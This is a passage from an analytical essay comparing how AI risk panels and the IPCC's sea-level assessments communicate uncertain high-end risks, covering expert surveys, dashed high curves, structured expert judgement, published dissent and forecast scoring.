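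The survey of specialists, though known for its alarming probabilities, contains evidence for this. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick their top three concerns from a list of 24, only 21.6 per cent included dangerous capabilities. Picking at random would have given 12.5 per cent.

The word "catastrophic" also covers more than extinction. Saeri and colleagues applied it to more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. An enormous cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone, and a researcher who feared one would probably have answered "malicious use" in the London survey. Treating a million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion in losses values each death at $100,000. Saeri and colleagues note that in forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 ranged from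 0.01 to 0.35 per cent.

Neither group represents AI researchers as a whole. Only 7.6 per cent of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited replied. Saeri and colleagues asked people to rate only the risks they specialised in, and acknowledge that those who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. They also report averages, which a few high answers can pull up. If eight experts say 5 per cent and two say 40, the average is 12 per cent, though most say 5. Their experts disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophe.

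O'Donovan and colleagues see their result as a correction to the attention that "AI safety" gives to speculative, long-term dangers. They also object to surveys that ask for probabilities, because these hide how uncertain researchers are. The objection has some merit, but their own question shows only that few researchers put extinction first, not that they think it unlikely. In the same survey, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

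### Are the panels quieter than the experts?

AI assessments have run low compared with specialists' estimates. The summary of the February safety report gives no probability of a catastrophe, and a reader would not guess from it that surveyed specialists put the chance from one kind of risk at 12 to 21.5 per cent over five years. The two texts don't contradict each other, since the report describes current systems and the survey covers the period to 2030. At least six of the report's writers are also among the survey's many co-authors, some of whom answered it. Evidently the same people can agree to wording without numbers and also contribute to a study that gives many.

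The panels appear to emphasise loss of control more than researchers who publish on AI do. Loss of control is one of eight risks in the 2026 edition and has the longest section, at eight pages of about fifty. In the London survey, answers about existential risk, about alignment and control, and about people losing their power to act came to at most 8.4 per cent. This gives some support to critics who think the UN panel leans too far towards catastrophe, but it does not prove overstatement, because the space a report gives to a risk can reflect how bad the outcome would be as well as how many people worry about it.

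The heads of AI companies may also be franker in private. Axios' *AI titans' biggest private fear* reports that almost all the AI leaders its reporters ask privately say they fear an engineered disease most, but are more careful about saying so in public. The article names none of the people who spoke privately, and five prominent leaders had signed an open letter about the same danger a month earlier. This is weak evidence of reticence, and it doesn't concern the panels.

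Retellings of the specialists' survey have instead made its findings sound more certain. Axios wrote that the experts "aren't hedging", although Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's own web page, says in a heading that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe, and only the text underneath attributes this to the experts' judgement. Treating the 18 as independent, at 10 per cent each, would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9^18). Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks overlap and would tend to occur together.

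### Why the forecasts of harm will be hard to score

In 2030 it may still be unclear whether 12 per cent was too high. The figure applies only if the world takes practical precautions, and Saeri and colleagues left them vague, so different experts may have imagined different ones. If governments take only some precautions, it will be hard to say whether to judge the 12 per cent figure or the 21.5 per cent one. A million deaths would be obvious, but people could argue for years about whether a $100 billion loss came from dangerous capabilities, from a cyberattack or from competition between companies, which the survey lists as separate risks.

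The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of the danger to humanity by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters included people who thought the long-term risks were high and people who thought they were low, so a good record on the settled questions doesn't show whose estimates of those risks to trust. The superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on tests, which is a reason to expect capable systems sooner than they did but little evidence of how much harm those systems will do.

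## How have climate assessments tried to correct for understatement?

After 2007 the IPCC still had to tell governments about rapid ice loss, a danger its authors could describe but not calculate. It handled the problem differently in each of its next three reports on sea level, in 2013, 2019 and 2021. Other researchers looked for ways to estimate the danger without a trusted model, and panels advising cities and states tried their own methods. Most of the difficulty comes from Antarctica. It has added less to sea level so far than mountain glaciers or Greenland, but the Antarctic Environments Portal reports that it is the largest source of uncertainty about future sea level.

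### 2013: a rough number and a hidden allowance

In 2013 the IPCC estimated that changes in the flow of the two ice sheets would add 3 to 20 cm to sea level by the last two decades of the century. The upper end is close to the illustrative figure that the 2007 authors had kept out of their table. The method was crude. For rapid changes in the ice, the 2013 authors treated every value between two limits as equally probable, and they used nearly the same limits for every emissions scenario. They explained that emissions might well make a difference, but that nobody could yet say how much.

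The IPCC projected a likely sea-level rise of 52 to 98 cm by 2100 under very high emissions. To get this range, it took the middle 90 per cent of the results from a set of climate models. It then labelled the range "likely", which means a probability of at least 66 per cent, to allow for uncertainties that the models did not cover. For a bell-shaped distribution, the middle 90 per cent is about 1.7 times as wide as the middle 66 per cent, so the label implied that the true uncertainty was about 1.7 times the spread of the model results. It also raised the implied chance of a rise above 98 cm from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent.

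Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, checked how regional panels had read this range. Five regional assessments that used the 2013 report's numbers had no IPCC author among their co-authors. Four of them read "likely" as a probability of 90 per cent, which undid the allowance. The fifth used the IPCC's general definition of 66 to 100 per cent. None used the intended meaning, about 66 per cent, although the sea-level authors had explained it in a letter to *Science*. A planner who built for 98 cm on the 90 per cent reading would think she was accepting a 1 in 20 chance that the sea would rise higher, when the sea-level authors meant about 1 in 6.

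The IPCC's 2013 report said in a caveat that a collapse of Antarctic ice might add up to several tenths of a metre to sea level. The caveat appeared in the text and in the notes to the summary's main table. Four of the five regional panels considered extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one gave the caveat as its reason. Kopp and colleagues think that most of these experts already knew the issue mattered. Five assessments are a small sample, but the panels had to read the IPCC report closely, and a busy official would probably make no better use of the caveat.

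The IPCC also considered one method its critics had proposed after 2007, which projects sea level from its past relation to temperature. Some of these projections were about twice as high as those from models of the physical processes. The IPCC left them out of its range because scientists disagreed about whether they were reliable, and it said there was too little evidence to give a probability for any particular level above the range. The measured rise has so far matched its published projections, which gives that decision some support.

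### 2019: advice that depends on the reader

In a 2019 special report on the ocean and the world's ice, the IPCC updated the Antarctic part of its sea level projections, raising the top of the likely range under very high emissions to 1.1 m by 2100. It also defined "likely range" as the span from the 17th to the 83rd percentile, which removed the ambiguity that had misled the regional panels.

The authors described the ice sheet's future after 2100 as deeply uncertain, meaning that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, which models and probabilities to use. They extended the summary's sea-level chart, which had previously stopped at 2100, to 2300, with fainter shading for the later years and bars for 2300 from a survey of experts.

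This was also the first time the IPCC had advised planners on how to choose among its figures. It said they could use the likely range for things that are easy to change later, but that those responsible for critical infrastructure should also consider levels above 1.1 m, including estimates in which scientists had less confidence. This lets the people who will bear the damage decide how cautious to be, as Rudner's argument about drugs and belt buckles implies they should, so the panel doesn't have to decide for everyone.

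### 2021: two ranges on one chart

The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* gives a likely sea-level rise by 2100 of 28 to 55 cm under very low emissions and 63 to 101 cm under very high ones. In the next sentence, the IPCC adds that under very high emissions a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150 "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes", though it has low confidence in these higher figures.

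The IPCC drew the higher sea level figures as a dashed curve on the same chart as the main projections. According to the caption, the curve is not part of any likely range. The chart also has a note that a rise of more than 15 m by 2300 cannot be ruled out with high emissions. The chart is in the summary that governments approve line by line, so they accepted the curve too.

Both ranges combine four sets of projections that treated the ice sheets differently. Two sets came from large groups of ice-sheet models, one from a single Antarctic model in which tall ice cliffs collapse, and one from expert judgement.

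| Method | 17th percentile | 83rd percentile |
|---|---|---|
| First group of ice-sheet models | 0.60 m | 0.90 m |
| Second group of ice-sheet models | 0.65 m | 1.00 m |
| Model with collapsing cliffs | 0.70 m | 1.30 m |
| Expert judgement | 0.62 m | 1.50 m |

The main range uses only the two groups of ice-sheet models. It runs from the lower of their 17th percentiles to the higher of their 83rd percentiles, which gives 0.60 to 1.00 m. Each group gives at most a 17 per cent chance of a rise below 0.60 m and at most a 17 per cent chance of one above 1.00 m. Both therefore give at least a 66 per cent chance of a rise inside the range, so "likely" is correct whichever group is right.

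When the authors add the other two methods, the top of the range rises to 1.50 m. The same arithmetic would apply, but the authors don't call this range likely because they have little confidence in the cliff model and in some of the processes the experts may have had in mind. The dashed curve follows the top of this wider range.

Under the 2021 method, a single high estimate raises the top of the range, and no number of lower estimates can bring it back down. Averaging the four upper figures would instead have given about 1.18 m, and a panel looking for a number that everyone could accept might have settled near 1.00 m. The 2021 method protects an unusual view that may be right, but it also lets one poor study set the top of the range.

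The main range leaves out the least understood processes of ice loss, as it did in 2007. The authors wrote that it includes only processes they could project with at least medium confidence. But the chart and the main tables of the full report now show the omitted part beside the range.

| Report | Likely rise by 2100, very high emissions | Rapid ice loss beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.52 to 0.98 m | Up to several tenths of a metre more, in text and table notes |
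| 2019 | Up to 1.1 m | Higher values possible, no figure in the main range |
| 2021 | 0.63 to 1.01 m | Approaching 2 m, as a dashed curve |

The 2021 sea-level projections use a slightly later baseline than the 2013 ones, so 3 cm must be added to compare them. After this adjustment, the top of the likely range rose from 0.98 m in 2013 to 1.04 m in 2021. Nearly all the added concern in 2021 is about rises above that range.

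### What the dashed curve doesn't tell the reader

The dashed line above everything else on the chart marks an 83rd percentile, though a reader may take it for the worst case. If emissions were very high, there was still a 17 per cent chance of a greater rise, according to the method that gave the highest figure.

The IPCC's name for the curve, a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", can mislead in the other direction. The IPCC glossary defines low-likelihood outcomes as those with a probability that is low "or not well known", and Kopp and colleagues say the second part of that definition is what matters for ice sheets. Few people who see the chart will look up the glossary, and many will conclude that scientists have found the outcome to be improbable. Before 2007 the IPCC did consider a large contribution from Antarctica unlikely this century, and its first three reports left rapid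 ice loss out of their projection tables for that reason. In 2021 it said instead that it could not reliably estimate the probability.

Very high emissions are improbable, which makes the label easier to defend. But there was enough research to draw the wider range only for low and very high emissions. Current policies lead somewhere in between, where the summary gives a likely range but no high curve. The low-emissions results suggest that rapid ice loss would add relatively little if countries kept warming to about 2°C, but nobody knows at what level of emissions it would start to matter. A planner who sensibly chooses a middle scenario therefore gets the least information about the danger.

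The summary's chart extends the likely range only upward. Sea level could also rise less than the likely range, and scientists do not agree even on whether Antarctica will gain or lose ice this century. Planners have good reason to care more about the high side, since a sea wall that is too short may lead to deaths while one that is too tall wastes money, but extending the chart on only that side gives a lopsided picture of the uncertainty.

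### Structured expert judgement

In 2007, Oppenheimer and his fellow critics recommended structured expert judgement as a way to estimate what models could not. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) applied it to Greenland and Antarctica. One of the co-authors, the mathematician Roger Cooke, had largely developed the method.

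Researchers first ask each expert questions from the expert's own field whose answers the researchers already know. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, judging that there is a 5 per cent chance that the truth lies below the low value and a 5 per cent chance that it lies above the high one. The researchers then check how often the truth fell where the expert said it would.

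Suppose there are ten test questions. An expert with well-calibrated 90 per cent ranges should capture about nine of the answers. Such an expert would have only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of capturing four or fewer, so an expert who captures only four is overconfident and gets very little weight from the researchers. They also give more weight to narrow ranges than to wide ones, since a range from zero to infinity would contain every answer.

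The experts then answer the real questions in the same form, for instance how much West Antarctica will add to sea level by 2100 if the world warms by 5°C. Finally, the researchers average the experts' probabilities according to the weights, which keeps minority views. If nine experts see no chance of more than a metre from the ice sheets and one sees a 30 per cent chance, equal weights give a 3 per cent chance. If the dissenter did well on the test and has a quarter of the total weight, the figure is 7.5 per cent. A panel seeking wording that all ten could accept would probably have dropped the possibility.

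The researchers drew 50,000 samples from the combined distributions to turn the answers into totals, according to Westaway's *Ice sheet contributions to sea level rise in 2100*. Bamber and colleagues then added the contributions of expanding seawater and mountain glaciers. They found a 5 per cent chance that the sea would rise by more than 2 m by 2100 in a high-emissions future, and a 5 per cent chance that the ice sheets alone would add more than 7.5 m by 2200 with 5°C of warming. They advised coastal planners to use scenarios above 2 m for this century.

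Comparing the experts' two metres with the 98 cm at the top of the IPCC's 2013 range overstates their disagreement, because the experts' figure had a 5 per cent chance of being too low and the IPCC's was meant to have about a 17 per cent chance. The IPCC never specified the shape of its distribution, but if it were bell-shaped, its 5 per cent level would be about 1.15 m, still much lower than the experts' figure.

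Linking the uncertainties raised the estimates by about 15 per cent. Warm water that melts one part of an ice sheet may melt others at the same time, so treating the parts as unrelated would underestimate the chance of the worst total loss. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a later paper, uses the same ice-sheet exercise to show how to model such links and avoid underestimating extremes.

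### Objections to asking experts

An estimate based on several experts' answers depends partly on how researchers combine them. Suppose one expert thinks the ice sheets will add between 0.2 and 0.4 m and another thinks between 0.2 and 2.2 m, with every value in each range equally probable. Averaging their probabilities puts the 95th percentile at 2.0 m. Averaging their own 95th percentiles, 0.39 and 2.10 m, gives about 1.25 m, so the choice of method changes the high-end estimate by about 75 cm. Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal disputed how an earlier ice-sheet survey had combined its experts' answers and proposed another method. In *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) defended the survey's approach and further analysed the alternative.

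Test questions are also an imperfect guide. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, a paper on coastal planning, says it is hard to check experts against known data when they are judging a process nobody has observed. Someone who knows how much ice Greenland lost in a given decade may be no better than other experts at judging whether an Antarctic ice shelf will break up in 2070. The paper also cites evidence that experts tend to be overconfident, even about physical constants such as the speed of light. Scoring experts on test questions corrects for overconfidence only to the extent that those questions resemble the real one.

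A survey of experts can also reflect the ideas current at the time. Bamber and colleagues published theirs in May 2019, a few months after Edwards and colleagues lowered the best-known projection of cliff collapse. The experts probably answered with the older, more alarming projection in mind, and might have given lower figures a few years later. The IPCC's 2021 report counts the cliff model and the expert survey as separate methods, but they may not be independent.

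Still, the exercise gave planners an estimate for the worst one case in twenty, which the IPCC had declined to give in its 2013 report. Willy Aspinall, a co-author of the study, said in a University of Bristol press release that looking only at the "likely" range could mislead decision-makers about the true risks. That is right for anyone who needs to know about such extremes.

### High-end estimates for planners

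A planner usually needs only a few sea levels to test a design against, rather than a full set of probabilities. Kopp and colleagues therefore distinguish projections, which estimate how likely different levels are, from scenarios, which are levels people choose as reference points for a decision.

Britain took this approach in 2009. Its national assessment compared its own high-end scenario, which later assessments call H++, with the IPCC's 2007 warning about faster ice flow. It recommended using the scenario for contingency plans and for deciding what to monitor. A careful reader could therefore use the 2007 report well, even though its table had no number for rapid ice loss.

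American panels copied the idea. In 2017 the US government published sea-level scenarios for 2100 running from 0.3 m, a straight continuation of the late twentieth-century trend, to 2.5 m, its estimate of the maximum plausible rise. The researchers chose each 2100 level first, then searched large sets of simulated futures for those that reached it, which gave them a path over time for each level and local figures for each stretch of coast. California and New York City based their own extreme scenarios on the 2.5 m figure.

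California then recommended that planners use the 83rd percentile of its projections where they could tolerate a fair amount of risk, and H++ where failure would be intolerable. New Jersey instead published sea levels with less than a 17 per cent and less than a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded. The top of its ranges came from the expert survey and the bottom from projections close to the IPCC's.

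Maryland's panel, by contrast, moved its cliff-collapse results out of a table and into the text below. An early draft had tables for both the well-supported projections and a set that included cliff collapse. Some panel members worried that readers would treat the two as equally reliable. The final arrangement is the same as in the IPCC's 2007 summary and has the same risk, but the worry was reasonable, because a table makes all its numbers look equally authoritative.

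In 2022, after the IPCC's 2021 report, the US government lowered its top scenario for sea-level rise from 2.5 m to 2.0 m. Any place that had already designed for 2.5 m would have planned for more than the new maximum. Lipscomb and his co-authors were concerned about this kind of "whiplash" when they argued against planning on unsettled results. But the harm depends on how planners use the figure. A harbour authority might build a wall for 0.6 m of rise now, on foundations strong enough to carry one for 2 m, and decide about the rest when the sea reaches a set level. If the extreme figure then drops, the authority has wasted some concrete in the foundations. It would have wasted much more by building the whole wall at once.

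The IPCC's 2021 report included another display that suits this kind of staged plan. It showed when the sea might pass levels from 0.5 to 2.0 m under each emissions scenario, with lighter shading for the less certain projections. For the lower levels, it shows that the uncertainty is mostly about when the sea will reach them.

### Storylines

A storyline describes the physical steps that would have to happen for a particular outcome to occur. The researcher asks what would cause the outcome, whether each step is physically possible, and how large the result would be if every step happened, rather than how probable the outcome is.

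The 2021 report explains its high curve with such a chain. In this chain, the world warms strongly and floating ice shelves around Antarctica break up earlier than the models project, so the glaciers behind them speed up. Where the rock slopes downwards inland, the retreating edge meets thicker ice, which flows faster and retreats further. In some places the loss of a shelf also exposes cliffs that collapse. Greenland melts at the surface and sheds ice into the sea faster than expected. According to the report's sea-level chapter, these processes together could add more than a metre to the main projections by 2100.

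Breaking the outcome into steps helps scientists see what to watch. If the large ice shelves are still intact in 2060, the steps have not begun on time and scientists can lower the figure for 2100. Separate steps also allow conditional estimates. Edwards and colleagues, for example, could give separate odds for Antarctica with and without collapsing cliffs, so they did not have to settle first whether cliffs would collapse.

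However, a chain of plausible steps can persuade people too easily. Every added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. If the 2021 chain had five steps, each with an even chance of happening once the previous one had, the probability of the whole chain would be about 3 per cent (0.5^5). A reader who accepts each step may find the end as believable as the beginning. Some of the steps would cause others, which raises the figure, but a storyline alone doesn't show by how much.

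Another weakness of the IPCC's summary is that it uses the word "storyline" but gives few of the storyline's details. Kopp and colleagues point out that these appear in a box in the sea-level chapter and in none of the charts or tables that people reuse. A minister who reads only the summary learns that the curve includes "ice-sheet instability processes", but not that it depends on the early loss of ice shelves, which scientists could monitor.

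### How much the high curve rests on

The IPCC's wider range drew on one model that includes collapsing ice cliffs and one survey of experts. For 2300, under very high emissions, the cliff model projected 9.5 to 16.2 m of sea level rise, while all the other methods together gave 1.7 to 6.3 m. The chart's note about 15 m therefore largely reflects one model, and later work has cast doubt on how readily ice cliffs undergo runaway collapse.

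That doesn't make the note wrong, since "cannot be ruled out" is a modest claim. But the same is true of nearly any outcome that scientists have not studied well, so the phrase doesn't help a planner choose between 15 m and 6 m.

It is too early to say whether readers of the 2021 report understand it better than readers of its predecessor did. Kopp and colleagues, who had all taken part in the IPCC's work, say success would mean that regional panels read "likely" correctly and consider outcomes well above it, but they leave it to future research to find out whether this happens. Specialists on the blog RealClimate described the 2021 curve as "a new high-end risk scenario", which is about what the IPCC intended. The American scenario report of 2022, also written by specialists, gave correct odds for some of its levels, such as a roughly 50 per cent chance of exceeding 0.5 m by 2100 in a world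 2°C warmer.

### Which fault does each method correct?

Some of these methods do more against fear of drama, and others do more to make up for a missing model.

| Method | If the fault is fear of drama | If the fault is a missing model |
|---|---|---|
| Widening the model range (2013) | Little help | Allows for shared errors, but not for a specific missing process |
| Main range plus high curve (2021) | Helps, since low estimates can't outvote a high one | Helps only once some other method supplies a number |
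| Structured expert judgement | Helps, since experts answer separately | Supplies a number, though nobody can yet check it |
| High-end planning level | Helps somewhat, since the author is proposing a test and not predicting | Needs a judgement about what is plausible |
| Storyline | Helps somewhat, since nobody has to call the outcome likely | Works without a number |

The timing favours Schmidt's view that scientists trusted what they could calculate. In 2013 the IPCC declined to put probabilities on sea levels above its range because it had too little evidence. By 2021 a model and a survey had produced estimates for those levels, and the IPCC included a curve approaching 2 m in the summary that governments read. A panel with a strong fear of drama would have left both studies out, and could easily have cited low confidence as the reason.

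The change may also owe something to who was involved. Oppenheimer, who led the criticism in 2007, and Robert Kopp both co-wrote the expert survey and have since worked on IPCC assessments. People who had argued for years that the tail mattered were now helping to decide how to show it. If the correction depended on them, a later panel without such members could drop the dashed curve, because the IPCC's procedures, as Kopp and colleagues describe them, do not require authors to show one.

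## Which corrections would suit AI assessments?

The IPCC could add a high curve to its sea-level chart because it had numbers from a model and an expert survey. AI panels have less evidence of this kind, but they can change how they collect their members' views, what they publish and when they revise it. The UN panel writes its own rules, so it could make most of these changes without outside approval.

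### Asking before discussing

A panel could ask every member for an anonymous probability before the first discussion and publish the spread. Members would then have less reason to fear looking alarmist and would not anchor on a famous chair's number. The evidence for anonymity is indirect, because the experiments by Caviola and colleagues tested people's willingness to warn, not their estimates.

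Suppose 30 of a panel's 40 members put the chance of some catastrophe at 1 per cent and ten put it at 10 per cent. If the panel looked for wording that everyone could accept, it might settle on "unlikely". If it published the spread of estimates, a minister could see that a quarter of the panel thinks the catastrophe ten times as likely as the rest do. The spread would also help journalists spot exaggeration. If a co-chair told them that catastrophe was close, they could see that three-quarters of the panel had put the chance at 1 per cent.

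The panel should ask its members for their estimates again after the discussion and publish both rounds with the members' reasons. If the ten high estimates drop because somebody produced new test results, the members have learned something, but if they drop and nobody gives a reason, the group has probably worn those members down. The same check works for low estimates that rise after a forceful chair has spoken.

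Anonymity means nobody has to defend a number, so a member who wants to sway governments can enter 60 per cent, or zero. Most members will also know little about any one danger. Jackson and colleagues report that few people understand both current AI and a field such as biological weapons, and that experts struggle to give informed judgements without data to start from.

Some participants in their workshop wanted to test whether AI systems could stand in for the missing experts. That would be cheap, but the estimates of AI's dangers would come from the kind of system the panel is assessing.

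Neither panel's published procedures provide for separate estimates. Bengio and colleagues came closest by using forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, but those forecasts do not show what the report's own writers believe.

A panel could also routinely ask each author for the worst outcome she considers possible. Critics would have less reason to blame her for her answer, because every author has to give one. This is plausible but untested. The question might also reveal dangers that nobody has modelled. Jackson and colleagues describe a more systematic version, in which assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and trace the harm each could cause. The assessors consider harm from the system's incompetence as well as its skill, and do not start from the dangers people already discuss.

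If each of forty authors has a 5 per cent chance of naming a baseless outcome, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent (1 − 0.95^40). A panel that printed only the worst answer would therefore usually print a baseless one. Each author should have to add a rough probability and the steps that would lead to the outcome. She should also have to name the mildest outcome she considers possible, since a panel can neglect that end of the range too.

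### Dissent in print

The *International AI Safety Report* already has a place for countries' nominees to dissent. The UK government's rules for the report also ask its writers to explain where and why experts in the wider field disagree. The government wrote these rules for the first report, but its web page on the report, last updated in July 2025, still says that dissenting views can appear. The rules don't give the writers, who know the evidence best, a right to dissent in the report.

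The UN panel's general disclaimer allows for disagreement but doesn't specify who might disagree or about what. Tucker and colleagues ask the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, how it handles minority positions, summaries of its meetings and its responses to expert feedback. They also want it to grade its confidence in fixed terms, as the IPCC does.

Saying that people disagree is of little use without the reasons they disagree. In its summary of the 2024 interim report, the UK government wrote that experts have "different views" on the risk of humanity losing control over AI. On its own, that sentence would be true whether one expert in a hundred was worried or 99 were.

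*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for how AI companies report their tests, offers a much better model. In its invented example, three of the eight members of a company's safety team dissent. One thinks that observations during the tests were more worrying than the measured results. Another doubts that the tests can predict what well-funded attackers would do and wants four to six more weeks of testing. The third thinks the forecasts of the system's abilities are too conservative and would plan for it to cross the danger threshold within three months. Three outside experts review the dispute and side with the majority, two to one, but call the minority's concerns "technically sound and requiring some redress".

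A government could act on this, because it shows how many people disagree, what they disagree about, and what they would do instead. But all three invented dissenters think the company has understated the danger. A panel that copied the example should add a dissenter who thinks the estimate is too high, or members may conclude that only one kind of objection is welcome.

Permission to dissent may also change little. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for running a single large project to build very advanced AI, cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where staff can formally report a differing professional opinion. Several American agencies have such channels, but fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using them, and retaliation has occasionally occurred even where agencies forbid it. A panel member risks less than an employee, but she may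 still hesitate to dissent if she wants to serve again or work with her colleagues.

The proposal also distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that oblige them to try to settle it. The safety report's footnotes only inform. A member with an employer to protect could use them to cast doubt on every unwelcome finding. The panel can reduce that risk by asking each dissenter for an alternative estimate and the evidence behind it, and by printing the dissent next to the finding, since the IPCC's experience in 2007 suggests that few people will look for it anywhere else.

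### What the estimate leaves out

For dangers that nobody can calculate, a panel needs to list what each estimate leaves out and whether each omission raises or lowers the result. Jackson and colleagues similarly call for methods to establish whether an estimate is a lower bound, a central value or an upper bound. This affects how governments can use the number, because a lower bound may be good enough for comparing two safeguards but not for showing that a system is safe.

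Their paper discusses several things that risk models commonly leave out. Not all of these omissions make the danger look smaller, so the directions of the corrections are less obvious than they look.

| Left out of the model | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Attack scenarios that nobody chose to model | Too low |
| Links between steps that must all succeed | Too low |
| Links between separate routes to the same harm | Too high |
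| Defenders' response to an attack | Too high |
| Attackers' changes of tactics | Too low |
| AI's part in past cyberattacks, which databases seldom record | Too low |

The two rows about links show why a panel has to work out the direction of the error each time. Suppose an attacker has two separate routes to the same harm, and AI has a 10 per cent chance of opening each. If the chances are independent, AI has a 19 per cent chance of opening at least one (1 − 0.9²). If the same advance would open both, the chance is only 10 per cent, so wrongly assuming independence makes the estimate too high. When an attacker needs both steps, the same mistake makes the estimate too low.

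Modellers often assume that quantities are independent because working out how they depend on each other is laborious. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be linked, and a model with ten has 45.

The UN panel's preliminary report has a section on evidence gaps and another on the limits of its mandate, and the 2026 safety report names the topics it dropped. Both panels could easily add whether each gap probably leads the report to understate or overstate the danger, though sometimes the answer will be "unknown". The authors might notice only the omissions that support what they already believe, so a panel could ask one reviewer to look for omissions that push the other way.

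### Revising when the evidence changes

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop could not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought that changes in the evidence, not just the calendar, should prompt updates. They suggested triggers such as the release of a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, and the failure of an assumption underlying the model. Detecting a failed assumption requires a record of every assumption and the evidence for it, so that someone can see which ones a new finding has overturned.

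The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has partly adopted this approach with briefs such as September's on the Hugging Face break-in. It still works to a fixed schedule, and says its next annual report has to be ready for a meeting of governments in May 2027. Hurried briefs may contain errors. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed publishing quick reports as preliminary drafts, followed by a final version after wider consultation.

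Waiting for events has a less obvious problem. Serious incidents attract attention, but nobody convenes a panel because six months have passed without one, even when those six months are the better evidence.

Suppose a panel gives a 50 per cent chance to each of two rates of serious incidents, about one a year and about three a year. If one incident happens in the next six months, the panel learns almost nothing, because the probability of exactly one is 30 per cent at the lower rate and 33 per cent at the higher. The chance of the higher rate rises only to 52 per cent. If no incident happens, the chance of the higher rate should fall to 27 per cent, because the probability of a quiet half-year is 61 per cent at the lower rate and 22 per cent at the higher. A panel that revises only after incidents would publish a warning after the single incident and nothing after the quiet half-year.

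The remedy is to choose the triggers in advance and to include reassuring ones, such as a safeguard that survives a serious attempt to break it, or a set period without incidents. The panel should also keep the annual report, so that it makes a new assessment even when nothing has happened.

### Protecting people who disclose risks

None of these measures helps if the worst evidence never reaches the panel. Workshop participants suggested a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for a developer, evaluator or government body that discloses a danger in good faith before anyone has found a fix. Governments would have to grant that protection, because a panel cannot.

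The workshop participants wanted a neutral body for AI, following the precedent of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Airlines and others in the industry had hesitated to share data directly with regulators, so a separate body collects the reports. The participants also proposed giving the public the general findings and only trusted technical bodies the details, since a full description of an attack could help an attacker. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, also cited aviation's incident reporting as a practice to build on, but warned in the panel's September press release that it may not be enough as AI agents become more capable.

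The precedent is encouraging, but it doesn't show that AI companies would respond similarly. An airline gains little by hiding a hazard that its competitors also face, while an AI company may be protecting a product that only it sells. Companies could also disclose a danger mainly to escape liability for it. The protection should therefore cover the act of reporting, not any harm the company later causes by ignoring the danger.

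If the law protects only people who report dangers, the panel could overestimate the danger. Suppose companies run 100 tests on harmless systems, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. They will get about five false alarms. A panel that receives those five and none of the 95 clean results will think it has found a pattern. A body that collects reports should ask each company how many tests it ran and for all the results.

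### Twenty forecasts at 5 per cent

Keeping score means going back to old statements and recording which were too low, too high or about right. Nathan Benaich, who invests in AI companies, does this in his annual report, making predictions in each edition and later grading them (Benaich, 2026, *The State of AI Report 2026*). The 2026 safety report comes close by opening with a list of developments since the previous edition, but the list doesn't show which earlier statements were too mild or too strong.

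Scoring gives panels a reason to avoid both understating and overstating a risk. One common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is 15 per cent, a panel that says so will score 0.1275 on average, and a panel that says 5 per cent will score 0.1375. If the true chance is 5 per cent, a panel that says so will score 0.0475 on average, and one that says 15 per cent will score 0.0575. Either error worsens the average score by 0.01, so a panel can't expect to improve its score by stating a higher or lower probability than it believes.

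But such small differences take a long time to show. Suppose a panel gives each of 20 unrelated events a 5 per cent chance. The table shows how often different numbers of them would happen if the true chance were 5 per cent, as the panel says, or 15 per cent.

| Events that happen, out of 20 | True chance 5 per cent | True chance 15 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 per cent | 3.9 per cent |
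| One | 37.7 per cent | 13.7 per cent |
| Two | 18.9 per cent | 22.9 per cent |
| Three or more | 7.5 per cent | 59.5 per cent |

If a critic called the panel's estimates too low whenever three or more events happened, he would wrongly fault an accurate panel 7.5 per cent of the time. He would also miss the error about 40 per cent of the time if the panel's estimates were a third of the true values. Exactly two events would hardly favour either possibility, that the estimates were accurate or that they were a third of the true values.

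Overstatement is even harder to detect. If the true chance of each event were 1 per cent, the panel's estimates would be five times too high. There would then be an 82 per cent chance that none of the events happened, but if the panel were accurate, that chance would still be 36 per cent. Someone who had thought overstatement and accuracy equally likely should therefore be only about 70 per cent confident of overstatement if none of the events happened.

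With 100 forecasts, it would be much easier to tell a true chance of 5 per cent from one of 15 per cent. The chance of seeing ten or more events would be less than 3 per cent in the first case and 94 per cent in the second. But members of the UN panel serve for three years, so at 20 forecasts a year they would make only 60, and many would not come due before their terms ended. The forecasts also have to be unrelated. If all 20 depend on whether AI agents keep improving, they will mostly come true or fail together, and will count as something closer to one forecast than 20.

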